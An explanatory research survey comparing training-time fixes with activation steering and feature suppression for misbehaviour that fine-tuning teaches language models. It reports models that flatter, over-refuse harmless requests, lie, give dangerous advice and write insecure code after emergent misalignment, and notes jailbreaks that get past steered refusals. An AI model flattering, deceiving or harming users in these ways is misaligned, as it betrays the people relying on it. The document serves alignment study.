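# Fixing the training causes of AI misbehavior versus suppressing the internal features that carry it

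## How training produces a feature and the feature produces behavior

A large language model is a neural network that writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece and draws one according to those probabilities. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. Training sometimes teaches the model behavior the developer did not intend, such as flattering users or cheating on programming tests. A developer who finds such a behavior can change whatever in training taught it, or leave the training alone and suppress the internal signal through which the finished model produces it. Choosing between these options requires some understanding of how training examples lead to behavior.

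Developers first train a model to predict a very large body of text (pre-training) and then turn it into an assistant (post-training). In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced its common form, DPO. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or a second network fitted to human preferences. All these methods use gradients to change the model's weights. The gradient of an example is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most improve the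 model's result on that example, and training takes many small steps in such directions.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (5,120 numbers in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba). Researchers treat each list as a point in a space and look for directions in that space that track a concept. A steering vector **v** is one such direction. Adding a multiple of it to the activations **h**, giving **h** + α**v**, strengthens a trait in the model's answers, and subtracting it weakens the trait. One way to find a steering vector for evil is to run the model with instructions to be evil, run it again with instructions to be kind, and subtract the average activations of the second run from those of the first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that finds directions without anyone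 naming the trait first. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few active units from a very large set, and each unit often tracks one recognizable concept. Here, "feature" means either a steering vector or an SAE unit.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). The group named this effect emergent misalignment. Its size depends heavily on the questions asked. In the original results, it appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6%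 of answers to a set of 48 fixed in advance, as cited in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

In a control experiment, the requests asked for the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. So the cause in training was flawed code that nobody had asked for, and the code alone was not enough. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version does misbehave if the test prompt mentions an educational purpose.

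Training data first changes the model's weights. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) computed gradients for 6,000 insecure code examples, 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and harmful answers that the fine-tuned models gave to non-coding questions. By chance, a random insecure example's gradient would point closer to those of the harmful answers than a random secure example's would 50% of the time. It did so 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% in a Qwen model, so the link is clear in the Mistral model and faint in the Qwen model. Both figures come from models that had already finished fine-tuning. Nadaf measured the first step of fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-14B and found that insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than the same code with an educational framing. The difference was small but had the same sign in 69%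 of the groups of test prompts.

The best-known evidence for the step from weights to features comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2.1 million units on GPT-4o's activations and compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They ranked the units by how much their activity had grown, tested the top thousand by steering, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misbehavior. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" unit, responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and to prompts in chat logs that tell the assistant to play an unrestricted character.

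Their explanation for its growth is that the model learns during pre-training to write in the voices of many kinds of people, and strengthening a malicious voice makes the insecure answers more probable, which reduces the training error. Strengthening that voice also brings out the other conduct associated with it. Reinforcement learning on a different OpenAI model, o3-mini, gave some support to this explanation. A grader that rewarded wrong answers with only a score also produced broad misalignment, which suggests that the model already had something for the score to strengthen.

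Steering tests whether a feature produces behavior. Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misbehavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on four open-weight models. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, steering a single unit raised the share of misaligned answers to 62%, while fine-tuning on bad data had raised it to at most 35%. Steering units picked at random from the same pool of 200 had almost no effect. How much a unit had grown during training did not predict how strongly it steered behavior, so growth is a reason to test a feature but does not prove that the feature affects behavior.

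Researchers dispute how far this account generalizes. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that a prompt draws more harmful answers the closer it lies to the training data in the original model's activations (an average rank correlation of −0.73 with distance, over 12 combinations of model and dataset). They interpret this as ordinary generalization rather than a wholesale change of persona. They also extracted misalignment directions from two versions of one model, one trained on bad medical advice and one on insecure code, and found them unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical version made it worse. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, report that misalignment and its reversal are both sensitive to surface properties of the data, such as answer length. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes, the educational code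 produced slightly more misaligned answers than the insecure code, the reverse of the original result. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, consider the reason for the broad spread an open question. The steering results hold up well within each model tested, but they do not support the existence of a single persona feature that a developer could identify once and suppress everywhere.

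### What it means for a feature to mediate a behavior

A mediator is a step on the causal path between an input and an output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the standard measure of its importance, the indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is a measurement of the output, and z is the candidate mediator. The first term is m when z takes its natural value z₁. The second is m when the researcher sets z to another value z₂, often zero, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If m is the share of harmful answers and z is the persona feature, the indirect effect is how much that share falls when the researcher switches the feature off.

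That part is often much smaller than the whole. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) removed the persona direction from a Qwen2.5-32B model trained on overtly harmful examples, and misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%, an indirect effect of 11 points. The other 10 points may have reached the output by other routes, or the direction may have captured the feature imperfectly. A single removal experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

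Even a perfect block leaves everything the model learned from the insecure code in its weights, so the behavior comes back if someone runs the model without the block. If training continues on the same data with the block in place, each gradient step still favors any change that makes the insecure answers more probable, including changes that bypass the blocked features. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that misalignment can return through such a bypass. A feature that mediates a bad behavior may also mediate useful ones, such as writing a convincing villain, and suppressing it weakens both.

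### When a remedy acts and what it acts on

Remedies differ in whether they act during or after training, and in whether they change the cause of the misbehavior or the feature that carries it.

| | Changes the cause | Changes the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **During training** | Data filtering, inoculation prompting, reward shaping, preventative steering | Feature constraints |
| **After training** | Retraining from an earlier copy, corrective fine-tuning | Post-hoc feature suppression |

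Data filtering removes or down-weights the examples that teach the behavior. Inoculation prompting keeps the examples but adds an instruction requesting the behavior, so the examples show the model following an instruction. The developer omits that instruction at deployment. Reward shaping adds a term to the reward or subtracts one from it. A feature constraint removes the feature from the activations at every training step, or penalizes its growth, so that the model has to fit the same examples without it. The data and the reward stay the same. Post-hoc suppression does something similar each time the finished model runs.

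The lower left cell has the fewest options, because the bad data has already affected the model by the time training ends. A developer can go back to an earlier copy of the model and train again without that data, which takes time and computing power, or can add further training to counteract it. The added training may only hide what the model learned before. Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 further examples of good conduct. The models then did well on the usual test questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding task.

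Preventative steering is hard to place in the table because it uses a feature, like the remedies in the right-hand column, but does so to change what the training examples teach. The developer adds the steering vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it when the model is used. With the vector in place, the model already produces the trait, so the training answers are already probable and the gradient does little to build the trait into the weights. When Drake and Eberstadt instead steered a Qwen2.5-32B model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 19% to about 28%, presumably because training then had to change the weights more to fit the examples. Reward shaping can also use a feature, by subtracting its activity from the reward. The table therefore has to sort remedies by what they change, whatever tool they use.

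### Training as a tilt of the starting model

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes the four remedies in the upper left cell with one formula and compares them in experiments. The formula comes from the usual form of reinforcement learning, where training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Fix a prompt. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, let p(y) be the same for a candidate trained model, and let r(y) be the reward. Training looks for the p that maximizes

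(average of r under p) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

KL(p ‖ p₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under p of log(p(y)/p₀(y)). It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from p₀. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best model would always give the top-scoring answer.

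To find the maximum, define a new distribution

q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that q adds up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z. Put that into the objective, and the terms in p₀ cancel:

(average of r under p) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀) = β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ q)

The first term on the right does not depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when p equals q. The best policy, meaning the model that chooses answers, is therefore the starting policy times exp(r/β), rescaled so that its probabilities sum to 1. This is usually called an exponential tilt. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. DPO has the same optimum but doesn't use a separate reward model. SFT has no explicit reward,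 but its target, the distribution of the example answers, can be written as the tilt that some implied reward would have produced.

Now suppose the reward has several parts, r = r₁ + r₂ + r₃, for instance one for accuracy, one for clarity and one, which nobody intended, for flattery. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r₁/β) · exp(r₂/β) · exp(r₃/β)

and the unintended part appears as a factor of its own. A remedy succeeds, on this account, if it removes that factor and leaves the others.

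For example, if a model flatters in 20% of its answers, the odds of flattery are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If the reward is 1 higher for a flattering answer and β is 0.5, the tilt multiplies those odds by exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7.39. The odds rise to 1.85, so the model flatters in 1.85/2.85, or about 65%, of its answers. If the developer subtracts the extra 1 from the reward, the factor becomes e⁰ = 1 and flattery returns to 20%. The subtraction has to be about the right size, because subtracting only 0.5 leaves flattery at 40%, and subtracting 2 lowers it to 3%, which may make the model needlessly cold.

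The other remedies also keep the model from learning to flatter more. Data filtering removes the comparisons in which an answer won because it was flattering, so the reward doesn't favor flattery. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering instead raise the model's flattery temporarily during training. Suppose the model flatters 20% of the time and the example answers flatter 65% of the time. To imitate them, the model has to multiply its odds of flattering by e². If a prompt or steering vector has already raised its flattery to 65%, the model has no further increase to learn, and it returns to 20% when the developer removes the prompt or vector. This requires that the prompt or vector have the same effect on the odds before and after training, and that the target answers stay fixed during training. Post-hoc suppression leaves the e² increase in the weights and tries to cancel it by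 multiplying the odds by e⁻² each time the model runs.

The formula treats each prompt separately. It describes how a reward changes the answers to prompts covered in training, but by itself it doesn't explain why a model trained on code would recommend crimes to someone short of money. Explaining that requires something inside the network that both kinds of prompt share, which in Wang and colleagues' account is the persona feature.

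It also assumes, as Bhalla and colleagues state, that the rewarded behaviors are statistically independent. The product form is only algebra and holds without this assumption, but a developer needs independence to read each factor as the control for one behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that when behaviors are not independent, the change in any behavior's frequency equals its covariance with exp(r/β) under the starting model, divided by Z. Flattery therefore rises whenever flattering answers tend to score well, whatever the reason.

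Suppose the same model receives a reward of 1 for each warm answer and nothing for flattery. If warmth appears in 80% of flattering answers and 30% of the rest, training raises flattery from 20% to 34%. The reward has no term for flattery that the developer could remove. Removing the reward for warmth would stop the rise, but it would also give up the added warmth the developer wanted. Shapira and colleagues derive a smaller correction, a penalty on agreement with the user that is just large enough to keep agreement from increasing and changes the trained model as little as possible. Applied to flattery in this example, the penalty is about 0.37 per flattering answer. It holds flattery at 20%, while warm answers still rise from 40% to 80%, compared with 83% without the penalty.

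## Suppressing a feature in the finished model

The advantages of post-hoc suppression are mostly practical. A developer can use it without the original training data and without knowing which part of training caused the behavior. It is also quick to prepare. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) computed steering vectors from 256 examples, and the method proposed in *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took under two minutes to train for an 8-billion-parameter model. The developer can adjust the strength at any time, and switching the intervention off restores the original model exactly. Suppression requires access to the activations, so customers who can only send text to a closed model cannot use it. A developer can also train the suppression into the weights, but that belongs with the repair of deployed models.

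### Finding the feature

Developers usually get a steering vector by subtracting averages, as in the example of the vector for evil. This is called the difference of means. If T is a set of answers that show the trait and N a set of answers that do not, then

**v** = (mean of **h** over T) − (mean of **h** over N)

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for computing a vector for a personality trait. The researcher writes five pairs of instructions, with one in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. The model answers the same 20 questions under each instruction, and the researcher averages the activations over all the tokens of the 200 answers. Averaging cancels whatever varies independently of the trait but keeps anything that regularly accompanies it. For example, if the trait is evil and the evil answers also tend to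 be shorter, the vector will partly encode length.

With an SAE, the developer has to find the few relevant units among millions. Wang and colleagues measured how much each unit's activation grew on 44 prompts, then steered with each of the thousand that grew most, at a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. For each of the 40 units that produced the most misalignment, they then tried 15 strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. The toxic persona unit had the strongest effect but ranked only tenth by growth.

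Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, consider such rankings an unreliable guide to what causes a behavior, and estimate the causal effect directly. Let **d** be a unit's direction, **a** the current activation, **ā** the average activation over many prompts, and **g** the gradient of the model's error on a particular bad answer. Resetting the unit's direction to its average level would change that error by approximately

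−(**g** · **d**) × ((**a** − **ā**) · **d**)

The estimate is large when the unit is unusually active and its activity makes the bad answer more probable. The researchers computed this estimate for bad and good answers to the same prompts and took the difference. This method doesn't require an earlier copy of the model for comparison. When they steered with the top hundred units from each ranking, the attribution ranking contained more units that changed behavior.

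The researchers applied the method to broad misalignment after training on bad health advice and to a tendency to endorse users' beliefs inappropriately. The same feature ranked first for both problems. It responds to outraged political writing, and they call it the "provocative" feature. Suppressing it to stop one behavior would therefore also affect the other.

### Three ways to suppress it

Each of the operations below replaces an activation **h** with a new one, **h′**, at one or more layers while the model writes.

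**Subtracting a vector.** The developer picks a strength α and computes

**h′** = **h** − α**v**

Subtracting α times the feature's direction removes the same amount whether the trait is strong, weak or absent. Too small an α leaves some of the trait, and too large an α makes the activation along that direction negative.

**Projecting a direction out.** If **v** has length one, the dot product **h** · **v** measures how far **h** extends along it. The developer removes exactly that much:

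**h′** = **h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**

After this operation, **h′** · **v** is zero. The operation has no strength parameter to choose, but it removes everything along **v**, whatever its source.

**Clamping an SAE unit.** The SAE's encoder E turns **h** into a list of unit activities **z**, and its decoder D turns **z** back into an approximation of **h**. The approximation is imperfect, and passing it on would damage the model's computation even if the developer changed no unit. As Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) explain in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, the standard practice is to set the chosen unit to a fixed value c, often zero, and add back the part of **h** that the SAE failed to reconstruct:

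**h′** = D(**z** with unit i set to c) + (**h** − D(**z**))

An ordinary SAE's decoder is linear apart from a constant, so this simplifies to **h′** = **h** − (zᵢ − c)**d**ᵢ, where **d**ᵢ is the unit's direction. Clamping the unit to zero subtracts its current contribution and changes nothing where the unit is inactive.

A two-dimensional example shows how these operations can remove something useful. Suppose the flattery direction is **v** = (1, 0) and the warmth direction is **w** = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and their overlap is **v** · **w** = 0.6. An answer with five units of warmth and no flattery is then **h** = 5**w** = (3, 4). Its warmth reading, **h** · **w**, is 5.

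Although the answer contains no flattery, **h** · **v** = 3. Projecting out **v** gives (0, 4), and the warmth reading falls by 36%, the square of the overlap, to 0 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Subtracting 2**v** does less damage here, giving (1, 4) and a warmth reading of 3.8.

An answer with the same warmth and two units of flattery is **h** = 2**v** + 5**w** = (5, 4). Subtracting 2**v** gives (3, 4), the warm answer without the flattery. Projection again gives (0, 4), which loses some of the warmth. So a fixed subtraction works when the flattery is as strong as the developer assumed, and does harm when it is weaker. Clamping would handle both answers correctly if the SAE had separate units for flattery and warmth and measured each accurately. If the flattery unit also responded to warmth, clamping it would remove some warmth too.

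Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more room for directions that barely overlap. But a model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions cannot keep all their directions at right angles, and the directions for related concepts are the most likely to overlap.

### How much misbehavior it removes

Wang and colleagues tested subtraction on their misaligned versions of GPT-4o, using each unit's direction as the vector. They increased the strength until more than 10% of answers became incoherent and reported the last setting below that limit. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting the toxic persona direction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the model trained on bad legal information. The 10% limit is also generous,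 since a commercial assistant that gave incoherent answers to one question in ten would be close to unusable. The strongest settings are therefore better evidence that the feature affects misalignment than that subtracting it is a usable repair.

A likely reason for the uneven results is that different training sets strengthen different units. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, obviously wrong advice activated units for sarcasm and satire, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Adding the toxic persona direction made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas adding the direction for a satire unit did. If a model misbehaves through several units, suppressing one will leave some of the misbehavior.

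Later work at OpenAI found a better target by looking for units that had become less active. *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a unit that responds to plain explanatory writing and is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns. When GPT-4o learned to give bad advice, this unit's activity fell further than any other unit's. Adding its direction back brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model tested. All the other units that restored good behavior made answers less coherent. Strengthening the assistant's normal character worked better than weakening a bad one, at least on these models and questions.

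When a developer can retrain a model, suppressing a feature instead may save little time, because retraining can work with few examples. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although even after longer training, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

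Suppression failed altogether in a study of warning labels. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on vulnerable code. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote vulnerable code in 16.7% of its answers to new requests. This rose to 83.3% after training on unlabelled examples and to 76.7% after training on examples with labels such as "DO NOT USE". The model trained on labelled examples also copied the warning into every answer. The difference between the two trained models was not statistically significant, but the rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests small samples.

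Enkhbayar then tried to correct the behavior by prompting, by steering and by further training:

| Intervention | Effect on vulnerable code |
|---|---|
| Prompts asking for secure code, a security expert's role or reasoning about security | None |
| A prompt stating "Your training may be compromised" | Fell to 0% |
| Clamping four SAE units to zero while the model runs | Stayed at 88% |
| Fine-tuning with the same four units clamped | Fell to 0% |

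The successful prompt has limited practical value because the developer must already know about the problem and the model may start refusing harmless requests. The successful fine-tuning slightly lowered performance on a standard programming test. Enkhbayar concludes that the behavior had spread over many units, so others compensated when the clamp blocked four of them.

The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the four units had little to do with the behavior. Enkhbayar chose them because they were more active when the model wrote vulnerable code, the kind of selection that Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn against. Multiplying their activity by two or by five did not significantly change the rate either. The success of the fine-tuning does not show which explanation is right, because fine-tuning can change the behavior with or without a clamp.

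Suppressing even a well-chosen feature may not be enough to prevent a behavior. Cui and colleagues found that suppressed behavior could be recovered while the clamp stayed active, so a feature can causally influence a behavior without being the only way the model can produce it.

### What else changes

Goyal and Daumé made the most systematic study of side effects. They tested five ways of computing and applying a steering direction on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each combination, they checked whether steering changed the target behavior, whether the model kept its general abilities, and whether it kept the behavior most closely related to the target. They then rechecked the related behavior under misleading or hostile prompts, which earlier evaluations had almost entirely left out.

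Their main target was over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They wanted the model to keep refusing harmful requests, so they added examples of proper refusals to the answers that the steering vector was meant to encourage. One method, partial orthogonalization, goes further. It removes the over-refusal direction's overlap with the direction for proper refusal, then projects out what remains.

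That method protects the wanted feature but leaves in place the part of the unwanted one that resembles it, as the flattery example shows. Removing the overlap with warmth from **v** and rescaling to length one gives (0.8, −0.6). Projecting out this direction leaves the warm answer (3, 4) unchanged. But it turns the flattering answer (5, 4) into (3.72, 4.96), which still extends 3.72 along **v**, compared with 3 for the answer without flattery.

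The table gives results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, as percentages. The last two rows are safety scores from a separate model that rates how harmful the answers are.

| | No steering | Difference of means | Linear probe | Partial orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests | 84 | 92 | 94 | 93 |
| Answers harmless requests, harder set | 43 | 58 | 75 | 100 |
| Safety on harmful requests | 97 | 93 | 87 | 94 |
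| Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak | 55 | 27 | 25 | 30 |

(A linear probe is a simple classifier, here one that separates compliant answers from refusals, and its weights serve as the steering vector.)

Partial orthogonalization does well in the first three rows. The model answers every request in the harder set and loses only three points of safety on ordinary harmful requests. In the last row, however, safety falls by about half on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Goyal and Daumé found that safety on jailbreaks dropped by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method. Leaving out the examples of proper refusals made little difference to any of the results, so including them had not protected the model.

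Their explanation is that steering makes the model more willing to answer prompts whose activations are close to those of harmless requests, including harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. In the Qwen model they examined, the jailbreak moved the activations of harmful requests into that region. This would also explain why the added refusals did not help, since those refusals were paired with undisguised requests.

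The second target was a form of hallucination in which a model ignores a supplied document and answers from memory. Steering raised the Llama model's accuracy from 35% to between 52% and 57% when the document contradicted its memory. With no document, accuracy hardly changed. The researchers then supplied documents that were on topic but irrelevant. For a question about who won the 1994 college basketball championship, for instance, the document would be a sentence about the 1996 winner. Accuracy on such questions fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%. Steering had made the model rely on documents whether or not they answered the question.

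The models mostly kept their general abilities in both experiments. The clearest exception was a vector fitted directly to the desired answers, which cut a Qwen model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 62% to 33%. In other experiments, steering a model away from a persona while the model runs has also reduced its knowledge, which preventative steering is meant to avoid.

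Steering strength can also cause problems, because researchers often tune it for the test at hand. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set it once per method and kept it fixed, as it would be in a deployed product. On questions testing for hallucination, two methods raised Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy from 58% to 84% and 88%, while two others lowered it to 28%. For the method that reached 84%, adding a role-playing instruction to the prompt removed more than half of the gain on a related score. These results show that a vector that works on one set of prompts can fail on a slightly different one, though the exact figures may not carry over, because the models are several generations old and all the tests used multiple-choice questions.

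Standard tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's writing. Izawa and colleagues increased the steering strength on two models until the text became incoherent, yet for five of the six traits they studied, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, moved by no more than half a percentage point. Coherence declined more gradually when the researchers suppressed a trait than when they amplified it, which is somewhat reassuring for the use of steering to suppress traits.

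### Narrower interventions

Most steering acts on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Izawa and colleagues argue that this is the wrong place to steer, because the total mixes the trait with facts, grammar and everything else the model represents. They looked for the attention heads that add the trait to the stream. Attention heads are small units that each copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head in a layer, they took the dot product of its contribution to the trait vector and the whole layer's trait vector.

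In each of the two main models, the same three attention heads in a single layer stood out for all six traits, which ranged from evil to humor. Setting the most influential heads to zero, starting with these three, sharply reduced the traits without harming coherence or MMLU scores.

The researchers then compared steering at these heads with steering elsewhere, scoring how well each method controlled the trait while coherence stayed above 80 out of 100. For suppressing humor in Llama 3.1 8B, steering the residual stream in the usual place scored 40.7, while steering the three heads scored 100. Steering the heads gave the best result in 20 of 24 comparisons. In larger models the relevant heads were spread over several layers, so they may be harder to find and steer as models grow. Because the same heads carry every trait tested, this approach is better at limiting damage to facts and grammar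 than at separating one trait from another.

A different refinement is to steer only when the prompt calls for it. Weng and colleagues multiply the steering vector by a gate g, which is close to 1 for prompts that need intervention and close to 0 for the rest:

**h′** = **h** + λ g(**h**) **v**

Here λ is the strength, and **v** points toward the wanted behavior. To set the gate, they collect activations from prompts known to need intervention and find the few directions along which these vary most. For a new prompt, they measure how far its activation is from the collection's average and calculate what share of the squared distance lies along those directions. If the share is high, the gate opens. In the flattery example, an accurate gate would subtract 2**v** from the flattering answer but not from the warm one.

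Weng and colleagues tested the method by using it to strengthen refusals against jailbreaks. Without the gate, steering cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 97% to 34%. With the gate, accuracy was 95%, and the model still resisted 97% of attacks by one jailbreak method, up from 4% before steering. An ungated method from earlier work blocked 99% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, but the model then answered only 8% of a set of harmless requests, down from 93%. The gate barely increased the running time.

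Gating can protect ordinary use from unnecessary steering, but a harmful prompt that the gate misses reaches the unsteered model. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write a harmful prompt whose activation stays outside the chosen directions, and Goyal and Daumé's jailbreaks already make harmful requests harder to distinguish from harmless ones. Enkhbayar observed a similar failure in a probe for detecting vulnerable code. When the model began with a conversational phrase such as "Here is an example", the probe's confidence dropped to about 0.10, even though vulnerable code followed.

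## Constraining the feature while the model trains

A developer can also block a feature only during training and then deploy the model without the block. The deployed model runs normally, with no gate that can miss a prompt and no steering strength to set. But the model still trains on the data that causes the behavior. Researchers can compare blocking a feature during training with blocking the same feature afterwards, which helps separate the effect of when a remedy acts from the effect of what it acts on.

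### Projecting a concept out of the activations

kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, introduced a method known as CAFT. The developer first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and looks for directions that represent unwanted concepts. One way to find them is principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the differences between the activations before and after fine-tuning and finds the directions along which they vary most. Another is to use an SAE. In both cases a researcher reads the text that activates each direction most strongly and decides which directions to block. For models trained on insecure code, some of the chosen directions responded to text about crime, violence or secrets.

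The developer then repeats the fine-tuning with those directions projected out. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model computes its activations and its error on an example, and a backward pass, which works back through the layers to find how each weight should change. Let **V** be a matrix whose columns are the unwanted directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. In the forward pass, CAFT replaces each activation **h** with

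**h′** = **h** − **V**(**V**ᵀ**h**)

With a single direction, this is the same projection that developers use on finished models. The backward pass goes through the same operation, so the gradient **g** loses the same part:

**g′** = **g** − **V**(**V**ᵀ**g**)

Suppose the blocked direction is (1, 0), and moving the activation by (3, 1) would reduce the training error fastest. After the projection, the earlier layers receive only (0, 1), so they do not learn from this training example to produce more of the blocked concept. The later layers' input is zero along the blocked direction, so they cannot learn to rely on it.

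kh4dien and colleagues tested CAFT on insecure code with two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral Small 24B. The PCA version reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in the Qwen model and 6-fold in the Mistral model, although their own summary puts the reduction at tenfold. Both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples also reduced misalignment, but CAFT models were much less misaligned at the same level of insecure coding, so the method does more than slow down learning. Directions chosen by a researcher also worked better than random ones.

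Their other experiments involved misleading cues that appeared in every training example, so filtering could not have helped. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fit a sentence grammatically, but during training the right answer always matched a stereotype about men's and women's jobs. When the researchers reversed the cue at test time, ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy near 0% on some tasks, and CAFT raised it to nearly 100% in some cases. CAFT failed on a task that required distinguishing questions about subject–verb agreement from questions about pronouns, because the researchers could not find separate features for the two.

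CAFT does not require examples of the misbehavior outside the training data, which could matter for a model that behaves well whenever its developer tests it. Emergent misalignment is easy to test for, and kh4dien and colleagues expect that adding examples of good conduct would work better there than CAFT. Another obstacle is that CAFT needs an SAE and human interpretation for each model, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out. The PCA version avoids the SAE, but someone still has to interpret the directions. The paper favors stopping training early and reports tests of this remedy on models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

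### The same feature, during and after training

Nadaf compared projecting out a feature during training with projecting it out afterwards in Qwen2.5-14B. To find the feature, Nadaf ran the model, before any fine-tuning, on identical answers under instructions that described the writer as either reckless or cautious, and kept the four main directions in which the activations differed at each of three layers. Projecting these directions out throughout training on bad advice completely prevented broad misalignment. Projecting them out of a model that had already learned the bad advice removed only 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). The feature seems to matter more while the behavior is forming than afterwards, though the later projection may have been a weaker intervention.

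The projection also eliminated bad advice in the subject the model was trained on, which the model gave about 90% of the time after ordinary training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the projection stopped the bad advice from spreading to other subjects or stopped the model from learning it at all. Either outcome might suit a developer who wants no bad advice, but a developer whose data mixes a useful skill with a bad trait would need to know which one occurred.

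Drake and Eberstadt got a smaller reduction with less damage. They projected out a single persona direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% when they projected out a random direction.

The table gives the share of misaligned answers in both groups' experiments. The rates come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

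| Operation during training | Training data | No intervention | Persona directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection from activations (Nadaf) | Bad advice | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Projection from activations (Drake and Eberstadt) | Insecure code | 4.8% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Projection from weight updates (Nadaf) | Bad advice | 26.7% | 26.6% | – |
| Subtraction from activations (Drake and Eberstadt, 7B model) | Bad medical advice | 24% | 50% | 16–19% |

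In the third row, Nadaf left the activations alone and prevented the weights that write to the residual stream from changing along the persona directions. This had no effect, probably because training can still change the inputs to those weights, which can then produce more of the persona even though the weights haven't changed along the blocked directions.

The last row shows that subtracting a direction has a different effect from projecting it out, not just a weaker one. Misalignment rose, as it did in the larger Qwen model, presumably because the model learned to produce more of the persona to make up for the subtraction. Producing more would not help under a projection, which deletes all of it.

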